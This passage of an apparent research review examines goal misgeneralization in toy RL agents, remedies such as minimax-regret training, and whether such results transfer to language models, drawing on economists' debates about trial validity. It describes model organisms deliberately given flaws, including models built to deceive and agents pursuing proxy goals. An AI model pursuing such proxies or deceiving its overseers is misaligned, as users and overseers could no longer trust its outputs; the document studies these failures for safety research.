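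A follow-up experiment in the paper shows how much inductive bias matters. The Cheese on a Dish agent receives each level as a stack of grids marking the positions of the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. In the main experiment, one grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish, because the researchers wanted to make the dish easier to learn. When they used one grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Extra copies made it much more likely to fail, although the reward, the mazes and the share $\alpha$ stayed the same. The 1% threshold in the table therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the dish, and it can't be assumed to hold for another game, let alone for a language model.

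Simplicity is a natural candidate for the missing bias. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give it a mathematical form. They replace the real training process with an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over policies and updates it after each episode. The learner trades off two quantities. One is regret $G$, the shortfall from the best achievable average return. The other is complexity $\lambda$, which is low when a large volume of nearby parameter settings performs about equally well. After $n$ episodes, when $n$ is large, the learner approximately prefers a simple proxy policy to a more complex intended one as long as

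$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_{\rm intended}-\lambda_{\rm proxy}}{G_{\rm proxy}-G_{\rm intended}}.$$

If the intended policy is optimal, the denominator on the right is $\alpha L$ from the previous calculation. Combining the two results suggests that thresholds vary because a proxy lasts longer when counterexamples are rare, when the proxy does only slightly worse on each one, or when the intended goal is much more complex than the proxy for that particular network. It also suggests that the threshold depends on the length of training, because with a tenth as many counterexamples, the learner needs slightly more than ten times as many episodes to switch.

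Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a Cheese in the Corner game without internal walls. In one run, 60% of the levels had the cheese in a random place. The agent first moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top left, going through the cheese when it lay on the way. Later, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The changes were abrupt, and estimated complexity rose with each one, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages over 25 runs. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have misgeneralized even though most of its training levels had randomly placed cheese. These results fit the theory, but Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between their idealized learner and ordinary training remains an open problem.

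Longer training did help in Cheese on a Dish, as we would expect from the inequality. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that agents with a 0.1% share still misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps gave limited improvement. That is only 7.5 times the original length, so it doesn't refute the inequality, but it does show that fixing misgeneralization by training longer takes a lot of compute.

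Neither theory addresses the order in which an agent learns things. When the two target objects in Brown and Young's two-stage training shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents came to value that feature more. They valued the new object's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap, and reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences considerably. This suggests that counterexamples may be less effective at removing a proxy once it is well established. The evidence is indirect because these agents did not lose reward in the second stage for preferring the old feature.

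### Training on the worst levels

If the trouble is that distinguishing levels are rare, an obvious remedy is to find them and train on them more often. The difficulty is that nobody has a list of proxies to check against. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes to look for levels with high regret, since an agent that follows the wrong goal will do much worse there than it could. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

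$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax-regret training sets up a game. An adversary, which is another algorithm, chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the agent has the highest expected regret, and the agent learns to make that worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

By Theorem 2, every policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The proof relies on the policy observing the whole level, so that one policy can be optimal on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels, including the deployment one.

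In the worked example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, which would raise the proxy policy's regret from 0.008 to 0.8. The policy that misbehaves in a fifth of those levels would do no better, because the adversary would choose that fifth. The guarantee no longer depends on inductive bias, because every policy that qualifies is a good one.

This result is much stronger than Theorem 1 but needs strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to reach every kind of level that will matter in deployment, and the reward must be correct on those levels. The second assumption holds in a maze where the cheese is worth 1 wherever it lies, but the paper acknowledges that rewards in practice may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. The guarantee also weakens if the agent sees only part of the level, because some regret may be unavoidable and the adversary may concentrate on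 levels where that regret is high.

The researchers tested two practical approximations. Prioritized level replay (PLR) samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store of 4,096 levels for further training. ACCEL adds small random edits to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a useful one. In the main experiments, these edits moved walls and starting positions but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

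Both methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred in the original mix. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions generalized well when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, a share at which ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret calculations was robust in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. Training this way took nearly twice the computing time for the same number of steps. Maps of the resulting agents' performance in one maze showed that an agent still did badly when the cheese was in certain positions.

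With no distinguishing levels to amplify, these versions failed. A variant of ACCEL still succeeded because its edits could put the cheese anywhere. The counterexamples, however, depended on its designers' decision to let edits change the cheese's position.

A simpler adversary, which selects levels where the agent's return is low, performed badly because it favored levels that are impossible to solve. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the adversary's stored levels in most runs. The agent had nothing to learn from these levels because no policy can earn any return in them. Selecting levels for high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when success is impossible.

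### Badly estimated regret

Regret depends on the best return any policy could achieve, which is usually unknown. In the gridworlds, the researchers could calculate this return exactly by finding the shortest paths. They also tested a more realistic estimate of regret, which is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus its current average return.

This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL combined with it did worse than ordinary training. The likely reason is that the distinguishing levels contain only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. If the agent always wastes time on keys in a level, its best recorded return is also poor, and the estimated regret is close to zero. Levels with ten chests offer more chances of a lucky run, which raises the estimate. The adversary therefore did not favour the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL's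 greater freedom to copy and edit levels seems to have made matters worse. ACCEL worked in the same game when it used exact regret.

This failure is worrying because the estimate is least reliable when an agent pursues the wrong goal consistently. The shortfall is visible only if the agent sometimes does the right thing, because those successes show what was possible.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, identify the same weakness in a closely related estimate. They study maze levels, a few of which have a locked door on the only path to the goal, and note that the hardest levels are unlikely to produce even one high-return run. When the critic predicts high future reward at some point in a run but the outcome is lower than predicted, their alternative uses the difference to estimate regret. It found hard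 levels better than earlier estimates did.

Mead and colleagues aimed to train more capable agents, and it isn't clear how well their method would work against goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall, so an estimate built on it could be misleading. The critic's error might also help by accident, since it would predict more reward at the wall than the agent receives when the coin is elsewhere. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid training on impossible ones. An agent that never reaches the intended goal in some kind of level would therefore get no extra training on that kind.

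### Letting a human choose between two goals

All of these methods need rewards in the distinguishing levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to test ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method designed to work without them. The agent first trains on ordinary levels. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, heading mainly to the right, and records images from the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the end of the level.

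A person can then look at one typical high-scoring image for each of the two candidate reward functions and pick the right function, which provides one bit of information. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. In a "prudent" version, no human chooses, and the agent learns to maximise the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
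|---|---|
| Scripted: random mix of right, jump right and down right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% could easily look like partial success, but the scripted agent scored only 3.6 points lower. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the difference comes only from better survival, since in one level the standard agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin in the same level. It still missed the coin in 28% of test levels, and without a comparison to an agent trained on moved coins, we can't tell how many of those misses are due to the difficulty of the levels.

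Besides the one bit of information, ACE needs images from the new kind of level and further training there. It therefore replaces rewarded counterexamples with unrewarded ones, and someone must still have access to levels where the coin is not at the end. The intended goal must also be among the candidates, in a form that a person can recognise from a picture. The paper suggests that ACE could become a full solution to goal misgeneralization, but its evidence comes from one game with one well-understood proxy. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard for other researchers to check whether it would find the right candidates in a different game.

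## Stating the claim that is to be transferred

When researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became much less likely to run past it. The claim that this result transfers to a language model could mean any of five things, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it would mean for the coin result | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can occur | Some language model, trained with a correct reward, competently pursues a proxy goal | One well-documented case in a language model |
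| The same mechanism produces it | The language model fails for the same reason as the coin agent | Experiments on the causes of the failure in both systems |
| An intervention changes it in the same direction | Distinguishing examples make the failure rarer in the language model too | A controlled comparison in the language model, with enough runs to settle the direction |
| It changes by the same amount | Going from 0% to 2% lowers the failure rate as much as in the game | The same comparison at the same dose, with precise estimates for both systems |
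| A remedy that works in the toy works in the target | Distinguishing examples make the failure rare enough for the model's intended use | Tests of the treated model in the situations where people will use it |

The order isn't strict, because a remedy can have the same effect in both settings but succeed in only one. Suppose scattering the coins cuts the failure rate from 45% to 5% in the game, and the equivalent change cuts it from 95% to 55% in a language model. Both rates fall by 40 percentage points, but only the game agent becomes fairly reliable. A remedy can also succeed in the language model with a smaller effect than in the game, if the failure was rarer there to begin with.

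One case is enough to establish the first claim. Mishra and colleagues provide several, in which models learned to choose option A. These cases are more direct evidence about language models than the coin agent used as an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A search that finds no cases wouldn't refute the claim because, as a commenter on Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) pointed out, a demonstration can show that a failure mode exists but never that it doesn't.

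### A shared mechanism

Two systems can fail in the same way for different reasons. *on model organisms 1*, a 2026 essay comparing AI safety research with biology, describes this problem in laboratory mice. Some strains get kidney disease, Alzheimer's or lupus, or at least diseases that closely resemble them. Mouse cancers typically appear in young, healthy animals, while human cancers often appear in old people with weak immune systems, so a treatment that cures the mouse may do little for the patient.

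An agent might run past a coin because it can't recognize one in an unusual place, while a language model might work out the right answer and then give a different one. Both would seem to pursue the wrong goal. More varied training levels could teach the agent to recognize coins, but the language model already recognizes the right answer, so varied examples would have to help it in some other way.

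Whether two mechanisms are the same also depends on how much detail we describe them in. In the maze agent, 11 channels tracked the position of the cheese, and we shouldn't expect to find their counterparts in a language model that answers questions. If the mechanism is that training produced the easiest rule that earned full reward, it could well be the same in both. But this loose description predicts very little, because it leaves open which rule is easiest for a given network. A claim of shared mechanism is useful only if it is specific enough to predict which proxy the language model will learn, or what would prevent it from learning that proxy.

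Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what different kinds of evidence about a model's internals can support. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in some layer predicts refusals, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If altering that activity changes the refusals, they can claim a causal effect under the conditions they tested. They still can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. By this standard, replacing the numbers in the maze agent's cheese channels showed that those channels influence its moves in the tested mazes. To claim that a language model shares the mechanism, researchers would need to run comparable interventions on the language model and state which of its parts correspond to which parts of the agent.

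### Equal effects

The third and fourth claims are about effects, which we can state more exactly. König and colleagues write the causal effect defined earlier as $\tau(a, y; \psi)$, where $a$ is a change to the training recipe $\psi$ and $y$ is the outcome. Researchers often measure the effect under a cheaper recipe $\psi'$, which König and colleagues call a proxy recipe (the name has nothing to do with proxy goals). The cheaper recipe is externally valid for that change and that outcome if

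$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi').$$

This is the fourth claim in the table. The third claim requires only that the two effects have the same sign. The definition applies to one change and one outcome, so a low-compute recipe can be valid for one question and useless for another.

Developers often don't need an effect to be equal in small and large models, as long as it changes predictably with size. For example, the best learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is, usually falls as models grow. Developers can fit a curve to the best rates for small models and use it to choose the rate for a large one.

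Construct validity is a separate matter. König and colleagues ask whether the causal question stays the same when researchers replace the change with a cheaper one, $a'$, or the outcome with a cheaper one, $y'$. The replacements are valid if

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a', y; \psi) \quad\text{and}\quad \tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y'; \psi).$$

The claim assumes the same training recipe in the experiment and the target case, so an experiment that changes the recipe can fail this test even on the model the researchers care about. For example, privacy researchers want to know how much private text a model leaks after pre-training, when it has typically seen each document once. Retraining a model is expensive, so they instead fine-tune a finished one on the private text, usually for several passes. Repetition increases leakage, while models tend to forget documents they saw once, early in pre-training,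 so the fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate the leakage. Using a larger model wouldn't correct this.

### Why small models are not enough

König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can't establish that their results extrapolate. The data look the same whether a trend continues or breaks just above the largest model tested, so someone has to train a larger model to check.

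Many such checks have succeeded for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and changes smoothly as models and datasets grow. The accurate forecast for the 67-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier is one example. These successes give developers some reason to trust the next forecast, and König and colleagues add that theory can sometimes provide a reason too.

The record is worse elsewhere. Several teams found that their curves for model and dataset size held only while the mix of pre-training data stayed the same. The unreliable comparisons of training data mentioned earlier are another example. An emergent behaviour, one that appears only above some threshold of scale, is the extreme case, since nobody can study it in models below the threshold.

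Goal misgeneralization has no track record like that of pre-training loss, and there is some reason to doubt that it changes smoothly. In the cheese experiments on stages of learning, agents switched abruptly from heading for the corner to heading for the cheese. If language models switch as abruptly, we might learn little about the next size up from a series of small models that all pursue the proxy. Small models might also give false reassurance if a larger model can learn a proxy that they can't.

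Some of the last three claims in the table can be true while others are false, even when source and target are both language models. Tice and colleagues had earlier trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems. Documents about misbehaving AI led to more misaligned behaviour and documents about well-behaved AI led to less, which suggested training on the second kind as a remedy. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of this remedy on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pre-training and reinforcement learning, one copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the aligned action. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that chose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage.

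On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. This may be partly because all three copies scored much higher and had less room to differ. The remedy did not carry over to more realistic tests. On five of seven chat evaluations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and on one of the other two the copy trained on bad examples did better. On tests of the models as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

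OpenAI calls these results preliminary and suggests that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. The experiment also differed from the earlier work in model size and in the training that followed, so it is hard to say which difference weakened the effect. Still, the remedy would have appeared to transfer if only the multiple-choice questions had been checked.

### Translating the coin game

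König and colleagues mainly have in mind small models that follow a scaled-down version of the large model's recipe. The coin agent isn't one of these. A language model's training questions contain no coins to scatter, so $a$ and $y$ have no meaning under the target recipe until someone chooses equivalents, and we can't write the equation for external validity without them. We therefore have to deal with construct validity before external validity.

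The multiple-choice experiment that Mishra and colleagues ran is probably the closest available equivalent. The translation would be as follows.

| | Coin game | Multiple-choice mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Small vision network trained from scratch with PPO | Pre-trained, instruction-tuned language model with further reinforcement learning |
| Without the change | Coin at the right-hand end of every level | Correct answer at option A in every question |
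| With the change | Coin in a random place in 2% of levels | Correct answer in a random position in 2% of questions |
| Outcome | Share of levels with randomly placed coins in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Share of questions with shuffled answers on which the model wrongly chooses A |

Here, "a coin in a new place" becomes a correct answer in a new position. Mishra and colleagues compared training with the correct answer always at A, corresponding to 0% scattered coins, to training with the answers fully shuffled, corresponding to 100%. After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) chose A on about 99% of shuffled test questions and got 26% right. After shuffled training, it chose A on 33% and got 67% right. This supports the third claim for that model. Testing the fourth claim would require the 2% condition, which they did not run.

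The correspondence is open to dispute in several places. Unlike the coin agent, the language model could already solve many of the problems before this training began, so it could either use that ability or adopt a new habit. This could make the intended goal easier to keep than in the game. It could also make the experiment a study of how training overrides existing behaviour rather than how an agent first acquires a goal.

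It is also unclear whether choosing A is a goal. The coin agent has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach the end of the level, while a model can choose A without any skill. Under the formal definition that Langosco and colleagues proposed, a rule that always outputs A seems to be a clear example of a "device". The other definition fits better because the model can often still solve the problems. Mishra and colleagues found many answers in which the model's written reasoning reached the right number but the model then chose the wrong option, usually A.

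These cases also matter for the outcome $y$. In the game, Langosco and colleagues put agents that died or got stuck in a separate category, as failures of capability. A language model that wrongly chooses A may have made an arithmetic mistake, so we have to examine its reasoning to make the same separation. Mishra and colleagues did this in two ways. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the answer always at A, a program that compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice on 19% of the questions, while a second language model, acting as a judge, found it on 66%. An estimate of how much an intervention reduces this failure could therefore depend heavily on the measure.

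The order of training has no counterpart in the game either. The models answered with only a letter in the first stage, gave the answer before the reasoning in the second, and gave the reasoning first in the third. The habit of choosing A may have formed during the first two stages, when the reasoning could not influence the choice.

Even the share of distinguishing examples is hard to translate from the coin agents to the language model. Two percent of the language model's 1,266 training questions would be about 25, compared with roughly 2,000 levels for the coin agents if they had their usual training set. The language model had also presumably read many multiple-choice questions during pre-training, with correct answers in every position. If those count as distinguishing examples, its share was never zero. This question doesn't arise for the coin agent, which had only one stage of training.

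Another translation, based on InstructGPT, would be closer to what people worry about because it concerns a model's conduct. The coin in a new place would correspond to a harmful request, where giving an informative answer conflicts with avoiding harm, and the 2% would correspond to the share of harmful requests in training. In this version, though, we don't know whether the training reward was correct. The multiple-choice version has a reward that is easy to check, but few people would fear its proxy. Anyone who cites the coin result as evidence about language models should state which translation they rely on, since evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

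### The dispute over artificial demonstrations

The same ambiguity affects a wider argument about "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Some alignment researchers expect this work to contribute almost nothing to making advanced AI safe. They think findings on such models will predictably fail to generalize even to moderately different or stronger systems. They also object that the work concentrates on strategic deception, which they consider a small part of the danger. Their doubt about generalization applies to the second to fifth claims but hardly to the first, and at least one critic accepts that demonstrations of scary behaviour may help the political case for AI safety.

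The defence is strongest for the first claim. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. The model almost always became Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were identical under both labels. So successful training on one set of tasks can ruin performance on another without any loss of ability. Barzdukas and colleagues concede that their construction may not closely resemble natural failures, but the result is still an existence proof. They also suggest that the mechanism may apply to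 natural failures at a suitable level of abstraction, which is a loose version of the second claim and needs its own evidence.

Other defenders have always wanted more than existence proofs. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Anthropic's 2023 proposal for this research, describes four degrees of realism. In the least realistic, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. In the second, the model misbehaves under conditions that favour it, in the third under normal training, and in the fourth despite training designed to prevent it. Only demonstrations towards the realistic end provide evidence about how likely the failure is. The coin agent belongs to the second degree, because the coin's fixed position made the proxy easy to learn.

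The proposal also includes a plan to map how features of training, such as the number of times the wrong behaviour earned reward, affect how likely misalignment is. The researchers expected to find general lessons that would apply to other models, and they wanted to test remedies. These are versions of the third and fifth claims, so the two sides do disagree here. For example, the proposal suggests that if training on human feedback removed the deception from every model built to deceive, this would be evidence that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice. A critic can reply that deception researchers installed may be easier to remove than deception that developed during ordinary training.

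Ward describes a way to argue for the fifth claim that does not depend on similarity. A worst-case model organism is meant to be harder to fix than any real system, so a remedy that works on it should work on the real one too. The argument still needs good reasons to think the artificial case is harder. Nothing suggests that a proxy goal is harder to remove from the coin game's small network, trained from scratch, than from a large language model, so the success of 2% in that game doesn't set an upper limit on what a language model would need.

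For models meant to resemble the real case, Ward recommends building several in independent ways and looking for behaviour they share. One of the sceptics accepts that a model organism designed to test a single, narrow prediction may well succeed, and objects mainly to exploring such models in the hope of finding something general. Agreement between independently built models would answer part of that objection, but it may be hard to get, since *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that how well researchers can interpret such models depends strongly on how they were trained.

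## What economists learned about carrying trial results to new places

Economists have argued for decades about when a result measured in one place will hold in another. Much of the argument concerns randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people, schools or villages to a programme or a control group and compare the average outcomes. Governments and charities often want to apply the results elsewhere. Toy experiments on goal misgeneralization resemble these trials because the researcher controls which agents get an intervention. Anyone who cites them as evidence about language models faces a similar problem.

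### What a trial establishes

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2007), in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?*, classes randomized trials among the methods that "clinch" their conclusions. If a trial's assumptions hold, a positive result proves that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some members of the study population, but it proves nothing about other populations. The simplest way to guarantee the same average result elsewhere is to assume that the new population has the same causal structure and the same mix of people, and the trial provides no evidence for that assumption.

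Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points in one kind of patient and lowers it by 30 points in another. If 70% of the patients in the trial are of the first kind, the average effect is $0.7 \times 30 - 0.3 \times 30 = 12$ points. In a town where only 30% are of the first kind, the average effect is −12 points. The trial result was correct for its own patients, and the treatment has the same effect on each kind of patient in both places.

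The causal structure can differ too. *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (Deaton, 2019) borrows Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's example of a machine in which opening a window sets off a long chain of contraptions that ends with a woodpecker sharpening a pencil. A trial on this machine would correctly find that opening the window sharpens the pencil, although opening windows elsewhere does not sharpen pencils. Each link in the chain is a support factor, a condition that must be present for a cause to have its effect.

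Repeating a trial doesn't necessarily reveal its support factors. Deaton gives the example of Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learned from hundreds of repetitions that the farmer's footsteps meant food. On Christmas Eve, the farmer came and wrung its neck. In statistical terms, Muller (2014) argues in *Randomised trials for policy*, extrapolation fails when the treatment interacts with some other variable, so replication helps only if we have a theory about which variables to vary. Every agent in the toy experiments, for example, learned from scratch. If this is a support factor for the failure, or for a remedy, a hundred more gridworlds with agents trained from scratch won't reveal it.

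Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, conclude that researchers should try to learn why things work, not only "what works". *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), their reply to critics, says that a trial shows a treatment worked somewhere, and that much more is needed to conclude "It will work here". They also reject the idea that external validity is a property of a study. The same result may apply in one new place and not in another, depending on facts about those places that have to come from outside the trial. They recommend, with caveats, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's formal method for stating which facts are needed to apply a result in a given new place.

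A larger sample can't replace this outside knowledge. In *Assessing External Validity*, Bo and Galiani (2019) show that the error in applying a result to another population depends on how much the populations differ and how sensitive the outcome is to that difference, not on sample size. Training a thousand more coin agents would therefore make the figure for the coin game more precise, but it wouldn't bring it any closer to the figure for a language model.

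Deaton and Cartwright also think that people undervalue trials by expecting them only to produce the same number elsewhere. In one of their examples, fertilizer raises the incomes of a sample of farmers in a trial by increasing their harvests. If all farmers used it, the price might fall far enough to leave them all poorer, but the trial result would still help to estimate that effect as one input to a model of the market.

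### Effects on the wrong group

A separate complaint is that researchers measure whichever effect is easy to measure. The standard example is Joshua Angrist's study of how military service affects earnings, which used the Vietnam War lottery for draft eligibility. Some men would have volunteered whatever their lottery number, and others would never have served, perhaps because of poor health. The lottery changed the behaviour only of the remaining men, whom economists call compliers, so the study could estimate the effect of service only for them. The average effect among compliers is called a local average treatment effect, or LATE.

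James Heckman and Sergio Urzua objected in 2009 that such an effect is often hard to interpret as the answer to any interesting economic question. Deaton agreed in a paper the same year. He compared the practice to looking for a lost object where the light is good, except that these researchers could aim the light but don't, and then say they were looking for whatever it shows. *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009) quotes both complaints and responds to them.

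Whether the draft estimate is useful depends on the decision. The compliers are exactly the right group to study if a government wants to compensate men whom the draft forced to serve, but they may not be the right group if it is considering a universal draft.

We can ask the same of the toy results. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduces the failure, which would help someone training another coin agent. Someone choosing training data for a language model wants to know the effect on a network that has already been trained on trillions of tokens. The researchers had good reasons to use small games, but those reasons have little to do with choosing data for a language model.

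### The case for a credible estimate

Imbens accepts that the local effect is often not the one researchers set out to find. They report it because the data support it, while extending it to everyone else requires different and usually less credible assumptions. Imbens would report the local effect and the extrapolation separately so that readers can see which assumptions each one requires.

He uses a hypothetical drug trial, in which some patients assigned to the drug don't take it, to show what is lost by leaving out the local estimate. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any average effect on survival between −25 and +25 percentage points. That range for the whole population would be the same whether the drug lowered or raised survival by 12.5 points among the patients who do comply, a difference that would surely matter to a decision maker.

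If researchers reject a good estimate because it comes from the wrong population, the estimate they can get for the right population may be a bad one. Imbens cites Robert LaLonde's 1986 study, which tried to reproduce the result of a randomized trial of a job programme using non-experimental data. The standard statistical models of the time could not do so reliably.

Imbens recommends combining imperfect studies. Suppose California is considering a 10% cut in class sizes. It could draw on a randomized experiment from Tennessee, a study from Israel that uses a cut-off rule, and one from Connecticut that uses natural year-to-year variation in the number of children. The Connecticut study is the most relevant to California, and the Tennessee study provides the most convincing evidence of cause and effect. None of them measures what the cut would do in California, but Imbens thinks a positive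 result in any of them should raise our estimate of the benefit there.

He also shows how an experiment in one place can test a theory meant for another. Let $\theta_s$ be the effect of a one-dollar price increase on household demand in state $s$, and suppose it depends only on the state's average income $X_s$:

$$\theta_s = \beta_1 + \beta_2 X_s.$$

Suppose non-experimental data from Connecticut suggest that $\beta_1 = -10$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, with income in thousands of dollars. If average income is 50 in Tennessee and 70 in California, the model predicts that demand will fall by 5 units in Tennessee and 3 in California. An experiment in Tennessee can test the Tennessee prediction. If demand falls by 5 units, we have more reason to trust the prediction for California. If it falls by 8, the model is wrong, but the experiment still gives a good measurement for Tennessee.

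Toy experiments could play Tennessee's role. For example, the inequality that Elliott and colleagues derived implies that a proxy goal lasts longer when the intended goal is much more complex for the network. If this prediction fails in a gridworld, where it is easy to test, researchers have little reason to rely on it for a language model. A success would be weaker evidence, because a theory can hold for small networks but leave out something that matters in large ones.

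Critics can still fairly reply that weighing Tennessee against Connecticut, or writing an equation in which only income matters, already requires the outside knowledge that Deaton and Cartwright say is missing from trials. Muller adds that it is incoherent to demand formal methods for establishing cause and effect within a study and then to guess whether another population is similar enough.

Deaton acknowledges that external validity is just as much a problem for observational studies, so it is not a reason to give up experiments. He cites a large study that found that black children in the United States were less likely than white children to rise above their parents' income position between 1989 and 2015. Many press accounts reported this in the present tense, though marriage and incarceration patterns had been changing in both groups. Likewise, observing deployed language models instead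 of training toy agents would give us more relevant data, but findings about one company's current model might not hold for its next one.

Deaton and Imbens disagree less about what to do in practice than their tone suggests. Imbens agrees with Deaton that we learn little from repeating the same experiment, and he wants experiments in settings that differ as much as possible. Both think economic theory should guide the choice of settings. They disagree mostly about how much a trial is worth before such experiments have been run.

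### Early sites and later ones

If we know how two populations differ, we can try to adjust for the differences. Joseph Hotz, Imbens and Julie Mortimer set out the conditions for this in a 2005 study of training programmes. The experiment must be sound, and people with the same measured characteristics must respond equally on average in both places. Every kind of person in the new place must also be present in the old one. In their data, separating people with recent work experience from those without was important, and adding further characteristics then changed the results very little.

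*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tested this kind of adjustment on an unusually large set of trials. The company Opower mails households a report that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save energy. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had run the programme in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Conditions for prediction were close to ideal, because the reports hardly varied between sites and the first ten trials alone covered 508,000 households in different parts of the country.

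In those ten sites, the reports reduced electricity use by an average of 1.71%. Allcott used their detailed household data to predict the average effect in the other 101 sites, which was 1.26%. His two methods of adjustment overestimated the effect by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. For a nationwide programme, errors of this size would mean overstating the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

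The method that missed by 0.66 points was less accurate than making no adjustment. In the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about 0.98 points more than other homes. The later sites had more such homes (36% compared with 12%), which raised the prediction by $0.24 \times 0.98 \approx 0.24$ points. The actual effect was lower. Across individual sites, the predictions were not positively correlated with the results.

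Allcott attributes the error to site selection bias, which arises when the sites that adopt or evaluate a programme tend to have larger or smaller effects than the sites where people want to apply the results. Utilities with wealthier and more environmentalist customers signed up sooner, and those customers also responded more to the reports. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and extended the programme to other customers later. Some of this selection was deliberate, but when the first utilities joined, neither they nor Opower knew much about where the effects would be largest. Before Opower's trials, an academic test of the idea had found effects three to six times larger than those in the first ten sites. It covered about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the researchers delivered the comparisons by hand.

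Selection was more direct in the toy experiments, because researchers designed or picked several of the environments to display the failure. An environment in which agents almost always pursue the proxy also leaves the most room for a remedy to help. We should therefore expect the failure to be less common and remedies to help less, on average, in environments that researchers choose for other reasons, though we can't estimate the size of these differences from the Opower trials.

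The economists' results suggest how adjustments can go wrong. Household data could not correct for features of a whole site, such as who owns the utility, if those features didn't vary enough among the first ten sites. Pre-training poses the same problem in the toy experiments. None of the agents has it, so comparing them can't show its effect, even if we adjust carefully for network size or the length of training. We would learn more about that effect by testing a few small pre-trained models than by adding many more games.

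Imbens could also cite Allcott's results. Allcott re-estimated the effects without the control groups, and these non-experimental estimates were poor. Randomized trials gave a biased answer for later sites, but trials from other sites still predicted the effect at a given site more accurately than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

Older evidence was too weak to show any of this. In the 1980s, the organisers of a large evaluation of American job training approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed to take part. The sites averaged 270 people each, too few for Heckman and Jeffrey Smith to rule out that the effect was the same everywhere. Similarly, if a comparison of two kinds of model with a handful of training runs each finds no difference, the effect may be the same in both, or the comparison may be too small to detect a difference.

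### A changed implementer

Selection can also affect who delivers a treatment. Allcott describes two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. Both admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher in hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better with drugs.

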